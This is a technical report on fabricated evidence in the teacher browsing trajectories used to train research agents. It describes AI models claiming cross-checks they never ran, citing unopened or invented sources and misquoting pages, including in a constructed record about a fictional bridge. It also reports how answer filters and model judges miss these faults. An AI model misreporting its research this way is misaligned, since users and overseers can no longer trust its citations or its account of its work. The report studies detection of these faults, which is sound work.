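# Fabricated and unsupported evidence in the browsing records used to train research agents

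## What a teacher's browsing record contains and what counts as fabricated evidence

A research agent is a language model that searches the web and opens pages, in one or more rounds, to answer a question, usually with citations. Developers often build such agents by running a strong model, the teacher, on thousands of questions, saving what it wrote and what its tools returned, and training another model, the student, to write what the teacher wrote. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, preprint dated 2027) defines teacher and student by their roles in this transfer. The typical student is smaller and cheaper to run, but the survey also covers open models that learn from a closed commercial model without access to its internals, and systems that learn from their own earlier runs.

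Developers commonly discard records that end in a wrong answer, but records with correct answers can still contain fabricated evidence. A teacher can give the right year or name while citing a page it never opened or reporting a check it never made. The student then trains on those sentences as on any others.

### How browsing becomes a training example

*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) describes one such pipeline. Its teacher is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which uses three tools to work on an offline collection of 15 million documents. *Search* returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt. *Open* fetches the text of a page. *Find* locates an exact string in the open page. In each turn, the teacher writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives the returned text. It repeats this for up to 150 turns, until it gives an answer. It never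 sees the reference answer. The teacher attempted each of roughly 6,000 questions 16 times, which produced more than 97,000 records.

Each record of one attempt is a trajectory. In a notation adapted from Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, a paper on reusing agent records for long-context training, it is

$$\tau = (q, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}, r_k, y), \qquad s_t = (r_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s_t$ one full step, $r_t$ the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the action (a tool call), $o_t$ the observation (the text that the tool returned) and $y$ the final answer. The teacher writes every $r_t$ and $a_t$, as well as $y$. The environment produces every $o_t$ and records which calls it executed. The executed calls and the returned text make up the tool log.

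The teacher may write a tool call that never runs. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes another family of research agents, lists malformed tool calls and calls to undefined tools among the noise in raw trajectories from strong models. A trajectory may therefore contain an "open" command that never fetched anything, and the only way to tell is to check the log.

What the log contains also depends on the tools. With separate search and open tools, pages that only came up in the results leave different entries from pages the agent read. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard questions that need evidence from several documents, Li and colleagues found that the final answer was right in 62 percent of runs where a page with the needed evidence came up in search, and in 87 percent of runs where the agent opened such a page. In *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the "visit" tool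 passes the page to another model, which gives the agent a summary and some extracted evidence. The log then contains that model's output instead of the page, so a quotation can match the log word for word and still not appear on the page.

The usual next step is rejection sampling, which means generating many trajectories and keeping only those that pass a filter. An answer filter only compares $y$ with the reference answer. Li and colleagues kept about 55,000 of their 97,000 trajectories this way, and *WebResearcher* (2025) describes a strict version that requires an exact match.

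### Which words the student learns to write

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to predict the words of the surviving trajectories, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the tokens of a trajectory are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a token after reading everything before it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in $r$, $a$ and $y$, and 0 for tokens in $q$ and $o$. Lowering $L$ means raising the probability of the tokens with $m_i = 1$. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the student reads the tool output, but nothing trains it to produce that output.

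This is the loss used by Wu and colleagues, in slightly different notation. They mask observations to keep external feedback from interfering with learning, and later papers have kept the convention. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) uses the same binary mask for search agents that also handle images. In *SKT*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mask tool output for agents that follow packaged instructions, and *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does so for general tool use.

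An exception to the usual masking is *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 50,000 trajectories of terminal commands, including the observations, which made up about 45 percent of the tokens. After fine-tuning, the results were close to those of ordinary masking, but after a later round of reinforcement learning the unmasked version mostly did better. Masking observations makes little difference to invented evidence, because the model is trained on the teacher's own words either way.

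An invented citation sits in $r$ or $y$, so every token of it has $m_i = 1$. Each training step on it makes the student more likely to write that citation in a context where the tools returned nothing of the kind. No term in the loss compares the teacher's sentence with $o$. Su and colleagues also argue that ordinary masking does little to train the student to combine evidence from distant turns, because the gradient signal that reaches an observation mostly concerns the next tool call. They did not test this argument on invented citations. How much of the habit a student picks up has to be measured.

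### A constructed record

The trajectory below is a constructed example that no model produced. The bridge, the county and every source in it are fictional. The reference answer is 1931.

| Part | Text | In the loss | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | In what year did the Orrin Ford Bridge open to traffic? | masked | |
| $r_1$ | I need a source on the history of the bridge. | target | none |
| $a_1$ | Search: Orrin Ford Bridge opening year | target | none |
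| $o_1$ | Result A: Orrin Valley History Society, "Building the Orrin Ford Bridge". Result B: Tessing County Archive, "Bridge committee papers", with the excerpt "Minutes, plans and letters of the county bridge committee". | masked | |
| $r_2$ | The history society's page looks most direct. | target | none |
| $a_2$ | Open: result A | target | none |
| $o_2$ | "Work on the bridge began in the spring of 1928." The page gives no opening date. | masked | |
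| $r_3$ | I have cross-checked the opening date against the report in the Tessing Courier. | target | unperformed check |
| $y$, first sentence | The bridge opened in 1931. | target | unsupported claim, though true |
| $y$, second sentence | According to the Tessing County Archive, it "opened to traffic on 9 May 1931" (address of result B). | target | unopened source; misquotation |
| $y$, third sentence | A register of engineering works gives the same year (an address that occurs nowhere in the log). | target | invented address |

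The log contains one search and one opened page, and its only date for the bridge is 1928. An answer filter keeps the record because $y$ gives 1931.

### Five faults

The archive citation is a case of an unopened source, because the teacher cites a page whose text it never retrieved. The fault is easy to miss because the page exists and its address appears in $o_1$. *DUET* (2026), a paper on agents that solve research tasks and agents that grade them, includes instructions that forbid this. The agent may not cite a source it did not successfully read, and neither a search-result title nor a page that failed to load counts as corroboration. The case would be milder if the excerpt under result B had given the opening date. The teacher could then have cited the excerpt honestly, because the log would contain its words.

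The engineering register's address is invented. The environment never returned it, and (by construction) no page has ever existed there. An address missing from the log may still be real, because a model can reproduce one from its training. A citation like that counts as an unopened source. A dead link may also be a real address whose page has disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, sort addresses that fail to load into two groups: "stale" ones, which have a snapshot in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and "hallucinated" ones, which have none. The archive has gaps, so a missing snapshot is good evidence of invention but not proof. If the tool log shows that a search returned the address, the teacher did not invent it, even if the page later disappeared.

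A misquotation is a quotation whose words do not appear in the text returned from its source. The archive quotation is one, because the log contains only a title and an excerpt from the archive, and neither mentions 9 May 1931. If the teacher had quoted the history society's page, which it did open, as saying that work "finished" in the spring of 1928, the page, address and visit would all be real, and the only error would be one word in the quotation. Rao and colleagues use the term "fabricated snippet" for quoted text that does not appear on the cited page. When a tool returns summaries, checking a quotation against the page can give a different result from checking it against the log. The log is the fairer standard for judging the teacher, because the teacher had only the summary to copy from.

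A claimed check is any statement by the teacher that it verified something, and many are genuine. Li and colleagues show a run in which their trained student looks for a writer quoted in Merriam-Webster's word of the day. It finds the name, writes that it should verify the entry, and opens the same page again. Rereading one page is a weak check, but the log contains the call. The bridge record has no call involving a newspaper, so its claimed check is an unperformed check. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in industrial maintenance, classifies a claim to have completed a step that is absent from the record as "procedural" hallucination, along with skipped and reordered steps. Vaguer claims, such as "I double-checked my reasoning", can't be tested against the log because they need no tool call.

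An unsupported claim is a statement that nothing retrieved up to that point backs. Badave and colleagues formulate this as a test of whether each entity, value and claim in the teacher's text at step $t$ is contained in, or follows from, the evidence available at that step, $\mathcal{E}_t = \{o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}\}$. At the last step of the bridge record, $\mathcal{E}_3$ contains $o_1$ and $o_2$, and 1931 follows from neither. If $o_2$ had also included the fact that the bridge opened three years after work began, the answer would be a fair inference and so would be supported. Applied strictly, the test also flags harmless background knowledge, such as the fact that a county is a unit of local government, so it needs a rule for which statements don't require a source.

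### False, unsupported and fabricated

A statement is false when it does not match the facts, and unsupported when the retrieved text does not back it up. Evidence is fabricated when the teacher reports a source, quotation or action that the tool log contradicts or does not contain.

"The bridge opened in 1931" is true but unsupported. Without a source attached, it would not be fabricated evidence, because the model would just be answering from memory or guessing correctly. A claim can also be false and fully supported, as it would be if the history society had misprinted 1928 as 1938 and the teacher repeated the date. The archive quotation is fabricated evidence even if the archive page turns out to contain exactly those words, because the teacher presented the passage as found when no tool had returned it. If the real date was 12 June, the answer filter would not detect the error, since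 the reference answer contains only a year.

A related fault, which falls outside the five, leaves no trace in the log. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from what it learned in training, and then cites a document that agrees. The document is real, the model had access to it, and it supports the claim, so comparing texts cannot distinguish this citation from one the model relied on for its answer.

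Published taxonomies define these categories differently, which affects comparisons of their rates. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) is close to the usage here. It labels a reasoning step "unsupported" when the step gives a concrete value that no retrieved document supplies, and uses a separate label, "conflict", for values that disagree. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use "fabrication" much more broadly, for any claim that the recorded trajectory does not support, which would include the bare sentence about 1931. They reserve "misattribution" for a claim that its cited document does not support, even if another retrieved document does. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, treat a trajectory as hallucinated only when its final answer differs from the reference, so the bridge record would not count as hallucinated despite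 its five faults.

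## What a correct-answer filter lets through, and what published recipes add

An answer filter checks only a trajectory's final answer. To score benchmark runs for *OpenResearcher*, Li and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the question, the response and the reference answer, and tell it to judge only whether the final answers match and to ignore the problem's background. A judge that follows those instructions has to pass the bridge record, along with any other trajectory in which the teacher reached the right answer with no evidence or too little.

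### Right answers without evidence

The simplest way for an unsupported record to pass a correct-answer filter is for the teacher to recall the answer from its training, so that the searches add nothing. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, tried to prevent this when they built InfoSeek, a set of about 52,000 multi-step questions generated from web pages and Wikipedia. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer without searching. It got 2 percent right, and they removed those questions.

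Their teacher, however, was the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which still answered roughly 8 percent of the questions without search. With search tools, it got about 22 percent of its attempts right. If it always succeeded with search on the questions it could answer without it, those questions supplied about a third of the accepted trajectories. That is a high-end estimate, and the model may still have properly looked up answers it could have given without search.

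The teacher can also guess from a search excerpt. Li and colleagues tested their teacher on BrowseComp-Plus with and without some of its tools. It answered 62 percent of the questions correctly with all three tools, 56 percent without the "find" tool, and 44 percent with search alone. In the search-only test it never saw a full page, so its correct answers came from excerpts, memory or both. Answers from excerpts are sound as long as the teacher cites the excerpt and not the unopened page.

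A third possibility is that the teacher settles on an answer first and attaches sources afterwards. The output format in *OpenResearcher* allows this. The teacher searches until it is confident, and only then writes an explanation with document numbers in square brackets at the ends of sentences. It has to cite documents even if it already knew the answer.

Sometimes a record contains evidence that doesn't settle the question. In *OneSearch-VL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to research questions about images and video. In one run they show, their 8-billion-parameter agent compares the heights of three Chicago buildings. The search results use inconsistent definitions of height, and the follow-up searches don't resolve the conflict. The agent's answer of 1,128 feet matches the reference, but it also gives a wrong antenna height. This run comes from a trained student, but an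 answer filter would have accepted the same run from a teacher.

### How filtering changes the share of faulty trajectories

Call a trajectory faulty if it contains at least one of the five faults, and sound otherwise. Let $f$ be the share of faulty trajectories before filtering, $c_1$ the share of faulty trajectories that end on the right answer, and $c_0$ the same share for sound ones. Of all trajectories, a fraction $f c_1$ is faulty and passes the answer filter, and a fraction $(1-f)c_0$ is sound and passes. The faulty share of what remains is therefore

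$$f' = \frac{f\,c_1}{f\,c_1 + (1-f)\,c_0}$$

Suppose a teacher produces 1,000 trajectories and 300 of them are faulty. If 40 percent of the faulty trajectories and 60 percent of the sound ones reach the correct answer, the filter keeps 120 faulty and 420 sound trajectories, so 22 percent of the training set is faulty. If the rates are instead 70 and 50 percent, the filter keeps 210 faulty and 350 sound trajectories, and the faulty share is 37.5 percent, higher than the 30 percent it would have been without the filter.

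The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{c_1}{c_0}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds of a fault by $c_1/c_0$, so it helps only if the success rate of faulty trajectories, $c_1$, is lower than that of sound ones, $c_0$. The gap has to be large to make a real difference. Reducing the share of faulty trajectories from 30 percent to 5 percent requires $c_1$ to be about an eighth of $c_0$, for instance 7 percent against 60.

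A developer can't tell from the overall pass rate which case applies, because the filter keeps 54 percent of all trajectories in the first case and 56 percent in the second. The teacher in *OpenResearcher* had a 56.7 percent pass rate, which is compatible with either. To find $f'$, someone has to compare a sample of accepted trajectories with their tool logs, and finding $c_1$ and $c_0$ requires checking a sample of rejected trajectories as well.

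Faulty trajectories can succeed more often overall, even though skipping the research probably makes the teacher less accurate on any single question. This can happen when the teacher skips the research more often on easier questions. Suppose half of the questions concern famous facts and half concern obscure ones. On famous facts, the teacher skips the research in 50 percent of attempts, and it is right 90 percent of the time when it skips and 95 percent when it doesn't. On obscure facts, it skips the research in 10 percent of attempts, and it is right 10 percent of the time when it skips and 20 percent when it doesn't. Faulty trajectories then make up 30 percent of all attempts but 41 percent of those that pass the filter, because most of the surviving trajectories are about famous facts.

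The *OpenResearcher* data are lopsided in a similar way. The teacher solved about 30 percent of the questions on nearly all of its 16 attempts and failed more than 20 percent of them on nearly every attempt. By those figures, the easiest 30 percent of questions supplied roughly half of the accepted trajectories. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the teacher did less research on these easier questions.

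Developers can lower $c_1$ before they generate any trajectories by removing questions that a model can answer without research. In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted questions whose answers appear only in video frames, so they gave each candidate question to a language model with no tools and to an agent with text search, and kept it only if both failed. *AREX* (2026), a paper from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on research agents that check and revise their own answers, describes a related step in which trial runs identify tasks that shallow retrieval can solve. The InfoSeek figures suggest that the screening model should know at least as much as the teacher, and the simplest way to ensure this is to screen with the teacher itself.

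### What OpenResearcher filters and what it leaves in

*OpenResearcher* took its questions from MiroVerse, an existing dataset that came with some trajectories. Li and colleagues discarded those trajectories. They found that the retrieved evidence might not support the final answer, that searches were often short or degenerate, and that tool use varied widely between parts of the dataset. They do not say how many trajectories had each problem, but this is a first-hand report of unsupported answers in a published training set.

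They kept only the questions and reference answers, and had their own teacher research the questions from scratch. To make sure the evidence was there to find, they first ran a web search for each question with the reference answer added to the query. This produced 10,000 "gold" documents, which together contain enough to derive the answers. They mixed these into the offline collection of 15 million web pages.

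The first round of filtering removed trajectories that exceeded the context limit, contained malformed tool calls or reached no conclusive answer. About 97,000 remained, and the answer filter kept about 55,000 of them. Neither round compares the answer or its citations with the tool log, so the new set has no direct safeguard against the first problem that Li and colleagues found in the old one.

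This is unfortunate, because the trajectories are well suited to such a comparison. The teacher is told to put a document number after each supporting sentence. Its instructions also define a citation format that points to particular lines of a displayed page, and the browsing tools number those lines. A short script could therefore look up most of the citations.

Li and colleagues come closest to testing evidence when they analyze how finding a gold document relates to getting the answer right. The analysis uses runs on BrowseComp-Plus, where people verified the supporting documents, rather than the training trajectories. Opening a gold document went with a higher rate of correct answers than having one appear in the search results. Of the correct runs, 99 percent had a gold document among their search results and 95 percent opened one. Of the 303 runs that never opened a gold document,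 only 7.9 percent (about 24) were correct.

On that benchmark, then, few correct answers were guesses made without seeing the evidence. But this doesn't rule out the other faults. An agent can open the right document and then misquote it, or cite others that it never opened.

The results for the training questions are less reassuring. Li and colleagues ran the teacher four more times on each question, both with the standard collection and without the gold documents, which had been gathered to support the answers. Removing these documents cut the rate at which the teacher hit one from 29.5 to 1.7 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 56.9 to 43.8 percent.

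Some of those answers may have had support elsewhere in the 15 million pages, and others must have come from memory or guesswork. Li and colleagues do not separate the two, and an answer filter would keep both. Even with the gold documents included, the hit rate was far below the accuracy. The paper does not define the hit rate exactly, but if it is the share of trajectories that reached a gold document, then nearly half or more of the correct trajectories reached none.

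The same experiment suggests that such trajectories make poor training data. A student trained on trajectories collected without the gold documents scored 6.4 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, against 54.8 percent for the standard version. The comparison may not be clean, because 54.8 percent is also the score of the main model, which trained on all 55,000 accepted trajectories. Removing the gold documents also changed how the teacher searched, not just how well its answers were supported. The answer filter, by contrast, made almost no difference to the student's accuracy.

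### What other recipes compare with the tool log

Several other teams add a language model that judges the trajectory as well as the answer. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more specific checks. Its agent writes short programs that call several tools at once, for tasks such as financial analysis, navigation and web search. The team first removes trajectories with broken code, missing tool calls or unresolved errors. A judge then checks whether the returned evidence supports the final answer, whether the agent interpreted intermediate results correctly, whether its conclusions stay consistent, and whether the answer meets every condition in the question.

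A competent judge with these instructions would reject the bridge record, since nothing in its log gives 1931. But if the history society's page had included the opening year, the answer would have support, and the judge could approve it on all four points. The text would still contain the archive quotation, the invented address and the imaginary newspaper check. Checking the answer against the evidence is much better than checking it against the reference alone, but it leaves the citations unchecked.

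*AREX* describes the strictest rules of these recipes. The final answer must be reconstructable from the collected evidence. The filter also removes trajectories that contain unsupported claims or references, contradict what the tools returned, or give an answer before gathering enough evidence. The rule on references should catch the invented address even when the answer is supported. However, *AREX* does not specify who or what applies the rules, how unsupported references are recognised, or how many trajectories fail, so another developer could adopt the rules but could not reproduce the filter.

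*AREX* also drops trajectories in which the teacher's stated confidence is below a threshold. This is unlikely to help with fabricated evidence, because the score mainly reflects whether the answer is right, and a teacher that remembers the answer but invents the sources is still likely to report high confidence. In benchmark runs of the trained AREX agent, 96 percent of correct answers had a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, while over half of the wrong ones were below 60.

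The process judge in *OneSearch-VL* has a weaker standard. After GPT-4o compares the answer with the reference, a second judge requires at least one effective tool call, logical consistency with the tool results, and no pointless repetition. The bridge record contains a working search and page visit, and it repeats nothing. Its log is also consistent with 1931, because a bridge begun in 1928 could well have opened three years later. The record might therefore pass, even though nothing in its log supports that date.

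Li, Zhang and colleagues use a mechanical quotation check elsewhere in the same pipeline. Each fact they collect for writing questions comes with an address and a supporting quotation, and a parser matches the quotation against the source text. They do not describe running the parser on the teacher's trajectories, where it would have been just as useful.

Zhou and colleagues have an independent language model review each trajectory from their teacher, Seed-2.0-Pro. The reviewer checks that the trajectory progresses coherently, uses valid and relevant tool calls, avoids redundant loops and is correctly structured, and that the answer is grounded in evidence.

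In InfoSeek, Xia and colleagues add a check that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for "search or reasoning shortcuts", a term they don't define. A shortcut concerns how the agent reached the answer, so a trajectory without shortcuts could still contain a false quotation. They also deliberately left shortcuts in the 24,000 correct trajectories from their teacher, arguing that a small model benefits from varied strategies early in training. They filtered more strictly in a second round, when the student itself generated the trajectories.

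All of these checks depend on what the log contains, and two of the recipes complicate that. In InfoSeek, a smaller model condenses the search results and adds recommendations for the next step, so part of the "evidence" in the log is another model's advice. In *HyperTool*, the results of intermediate calls stay inside the program, and only its final output goes back to the agent. Du and colleagues also shorten older tool results while the teacher is working, but store the full versions in the training record. A judge reading this record may therefore find support for a statement in text that was no longer in the teacher's context.

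### How much the filters remove, and whether it helps

In the papers that name the judge or describe its type, it is a language model. Du and colleagues query theirs several times and keep a trajectory only if most verdicts are favourable. This can help if the judge's mistakes vary from one query to the next. If the judge misses a certain kind of fault 30 percent of the time, independently at each query, a majority of three verdicts misses it 22 percent of the time. But if the judge misses the fault 60 percent of the time, the majority misses it 65 percent of the time, which is worse than a single verdict. If the judge makes the same mistake at every query, the majority verdict is no better than a single one.

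The next table gives the size of four filtering steps for which the papers report totals before and after.

| Filtering step | Source of the trajectories | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: answer filter | teacher, GPT-OSS-120B | about 97,000 | about 55,000 | 57% |
| Xia and colleagues, first round: answer filter | teacher, Qwen2.5-72B | about 110,000 | about 24,000 | 22% |
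| Xia and colleagues, second round: Gemini 2.5 Flash | student with 3 billion parameters | 16,494 | 3,450 | 21% |
| Zhou and colleagues: language-model judge | teacher, Seed-2.0-Pro | 3,534 | 2,301 | 65% |

The last row assumes one trajectory for each of the 3,534 questions, as the description implies. The 1,233 trajectories that Zhou and colleagues dropped include malformed and aimless ones as well as those with unsupported answers. *OneSearch-VL* ends up with about 110,000 trajectories across its three types of input, but Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many the process judge rejected.

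A paper that reports only how many trajectories its judge discarded does not show how well the judge finds faults, because a good judge and a poor one can discard the same number. If a judge flags a share $R$ of faulty trajectories (its recall) and a share $p$ of sound ones (its false-positive rate), dropping everything it flags multiplies the odds of a fault by $(1-R)/(1-p)$. In the second case above, 37.5 percent of accepted trajectories are faulty. A judge with a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent discards 29 percent of that set and lowers the faulty share to 21 percent. A judge with a recall of 30 percent and a false-positive rate of 28 percent also discards 29 percent, but leaves the faulty share at 37 percent.

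A direct test of the evidence check would train one student on checked data and another on the same amount of unchecked data. Xia and colleagues compared InfoSeek with older question sets but did not run such a test for their shortcut check. The ablations in *AREX*, which remove one part of the method at a time, cover the order of training, the choice of steps to emphasise and the reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the mixture of image and video trajectories. In the main experiments of Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuning on filtered trajectories raised accuracy on a video research benchmark from 30.0 percent for the untrained model to 36.7 percent, but training on unfiltered trajectories might have produced the same gain.

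Two results come closer, although neither concerns a filter. *AREX* gives extra training on "key steps", which it selects with simple rules. A step qualifies only if it is based on what the tools returned, such as a result that introduces relevant evidence, and the agent's own claim of progress is not enough. When the AREX team replaced these steps with random ones, accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard browsing questions, fell from 82.5 to 74.1 percent. The rules also favour difficult and decisive steps, so the gain is not due to evidence alone.

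The other result comes from the reinforcement learning stage of *OneSearch-VL*, where a judge scores how fully the tool results establish the facts the question requires, and whether the agent's reasoning follows from them. Adding this score to the rewards for correct answers and good queries raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.3 to 59.0 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured only correct answers, so we don't know whether the agent invented fewer sources.

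## How often it happens: published rates and a hand-read sample

The value of any filter depends on how many accepted trajectories are faulty. The direct way to measure this is to compare each teacher trajectory that passed an answer filter with its tool log and count the faulty ones. A brief search found no published audit of this kind for web-browsing teachers, although one could exist in an appendix or a dataset's documentation.

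*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports unsupported claims in a neighbouring field, customer-support agents. Its agent learns from a teacher's trajectories, and the paper warns that these can contain statements the evidence does not support. On one test, assessors flagged unsupported factual claims in 5.0 percent of the fine-tuned student's answers. The teacher's rate could be higher or lower.

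The closest figures for search come from other agents and other tasks.

### Unsupported claims behind correct answers

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* has the most useful published rates, because Jeon, Yoo and Lee counted errors separately among trajectories that ended on the right answer. They ran Search-R1, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to alternate between reasoning and searching. It answered 500 questions from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which require facts from more than one passage. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method.

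People then sorted the trajectories by type of error, using provisional labels from a language model as a guide. Each trajectory seems to have one label, since the shares add up to 100 percent. "No evidence" means the agent relied on a claim it made up, and "irrelevant document" means it attributed a claim to a retrieved passage that did not support it.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
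|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 500 | 281 | 194 | about 56 |
| **Among correct answers** | | | |
| No error | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| No evidence | 11.3% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Irrelevant document | 4.3% | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Other errors | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| **Among all 500** | | | |
| No error | 45.2% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| No evidence | 13.0% | 14.8% | 21.6% |

Between a fifth and just over half of the correct answers therefore came from trajectories with at least one error. The "no evidence" row most clearly fits this report's definition of an unsupported claim. Most of the "irrelevant document" cases probably fit it too, which would bring the shares to about 16, 52 and 40 percent. The MuSiQue figures are uncertain because 31.0 percent of so few correct answers is only about 17 trajectories. With sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 44 percent.

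In the same table, keeping only trajectories with correct answers raises the error-free share on HotpotQA from 45.2 to 80.4 percent. Much of that rise follows from the labelling, since a trajectory with a wrong answer nearly always gets some error label. The "no evidence" share hardly falls on HotpotQA and rises on the other two datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, about 57 percent of the trajectories with this label ended on the right answer, compared with 36 percent of the others.

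Giving each trajectory only one label exaggerates this effect. A trajectory with both a failed search and an invented claim may count only as a failed search, and such trajectories mostly end in wrong answers. The "no evidence" share among all 500 is therefore probably too low. Even so, these numbers give no reason to think that an answer filter removes claims made without evidence.

A strong teacher might do better or worse than Search-R1. It should search more persistently, but it has also memorized more, so it can answer more questions without finding anything. Facts from Wikipedia are especially easy to memorize. The trajectories are also short, averaging 2.6 to 3.6 steps, while the teacher in *OpenResearcher* could take up to 150 turns. The labels have no category for unopened sources, misquotations, invented addresses or unperformed checks, so the table doesn't show how common those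 are.

### Invented references without search tools

The largest count of invented sources comes from research mathematics. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 research-level problems and generated teacher solutions as training data. In 25 of the 100 random teacher trajectories they read, the model never attempted the problem. They also noticed that the models often used citations to make their answers look grounded.

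In a follow-up test, eight open-weight models each answered 90 of the problems without internet access. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, picked out everything in the 720 reasoning traces that looked like a reference to a paper, book or website. A search agent then ran several online searches for each source before judging whether it was real. It judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions (17.6 percent) fake. At least one fake appeared in 389 traces (54.0 percent).

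The search agent could have missed real but obscure papers, which would make these rates too high. But it checked only that each source exists, so a real paper with an invented theorem attributed to it would pass.

The eight models form four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same family.

| Older → newer model | Mentions per trace | Fakes per trace | Share of mentions judged fake |
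|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking → Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B → Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

Together, the newer models wrote 5.6 times as many references as the older ones and 5.0 times as many fakes. About 19 percent of the older models' references were fake, compared with about 17 percent of the newer models', so the newer models invented more sources mainly because they cited more. The larger number of fakes still matters to someone building a training set, because the student model trains on every fake reference that gets through.

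Son and colleagues suggest that changes in training may explain the increase. Developers now often train models with search and citation tools and reward them for grounding their claims in retrieved sources. A model may learn from this that a good answer contains references, and then make them up when it has no tool to find them. This remains a conjecture because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training data, and no experiment in the paper separates these causes.

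If the conjecture is right, the 54.0 percent figure is a poor estimate for a teacher with a working search tool, because that teacher has real sources to cite. The risk of fabrication would then be greatest when its searches return nothing useful.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was one of the two models that produced the training trajectories. The paper also reports results for a closely related model, its "Thinking" version, which answered 500 of the problems with ordinary instructions. Claude Opus 5 found fabricated citations in 38 percent of the responses. This model, too, had no search, and nobody had filtered its responses for correctness.

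### Agents that browse

In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured unsupported claims in agents with real web access. They put OpenAI's o3 into four agent frameworks and ran each on 300 BrowseComp questions. A second copy of o3, acting as judge, split the agent's explanation of its answer into at most ten claims and looked for support in everything the tools had returned.

The average share of unsupported claims was 19.0 percent in SLIM, the framework Yen and colleagues designed, 46.8 percent in Search-o1, 56.7 percent in ReAct and 96.2 percent in Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. But these averages cover only trajectories in which the agent gave a wrong answer, all of which an answer filter would remove.

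Wrong answers to BrowseComp questions also tend to rely on unsupported claims, because the agent has to argue that its candidate meets conditions the candidate doesn't meet. In one example, the right answer is a Kenyan actor, but the agent names a Filipino singer and writes that she "satisfies every clue". Two of the agent's four statements have no support in the log.

The averages also come from groups of very different sizes, about 49 trajectories for SLIM and about 276 for ReAct, based on the reported shares of correct answers and abstentions.

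The effect of the framework does carry over to a teacher. ReAct loads the text of ten search results into the context at every search, so the agent often runs out of space and then has to answer without tools. A strong teacher would also have to write from memory at that point. Changing the teacher's tools or context limit would therefore probably change the rate of unsupported claims, even with the same model and questions.

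*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that end in a decision, such as whether to refund a customer, ban a forum user or revert a Wikipedia edit. The agent has to find the page with the evidence that settles each case. A script extracted numbers, names, addresses and page titles from the agent's stated reasoning and looked for them in the pages the agent had visited and in the reference facts for the task. Of 2,424 trajectories from eight models, 12.6 percent contained at least one item that appeared in neither.

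The script distinguishes two kinds of invention. A "fabricated URL" is an address the agent cites but never visited, which would usually count as an unopened source in this report. A "synthetic detail" is a number, date or quantity that no visited page contains. A trajectory can have both, so the two rates need not add up to the total.

The 12.6 percent figure is probably too low for agents working under ordinary conditions. When agents had no hints about where to look, the rate ranged from 6.0 to 32.2 percent depending on the model and the type of task, and 21 of the 24 rates were above 12.6 percent. Running eight models on the 115 tasks gives only 920 trajectories, so the total of 2,424 presumably includes runs with hints.

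The script also accepts any claim that matches the reference facts, so it misses cases where an agent states a correct fact that it never saw. This is the fault that an answer filter is most likely to let through. Because the script matches text literally, it may also flag a number only because the agent wrote it in a different format.

These tasks show how easily an agent can reach the right decision without the evidence. In forum cases that depended on a user's history, the agents averaged 70.8 percent for their decisions but 5.0 percent for their reasoning. The reasoning score measured how well they identified and used the relevant facts. There were only eight possible verdicts, and the visible part of a case was often enough to guess the right one. Questions with few possible answers are a risky source of training trajectories for the same reason.

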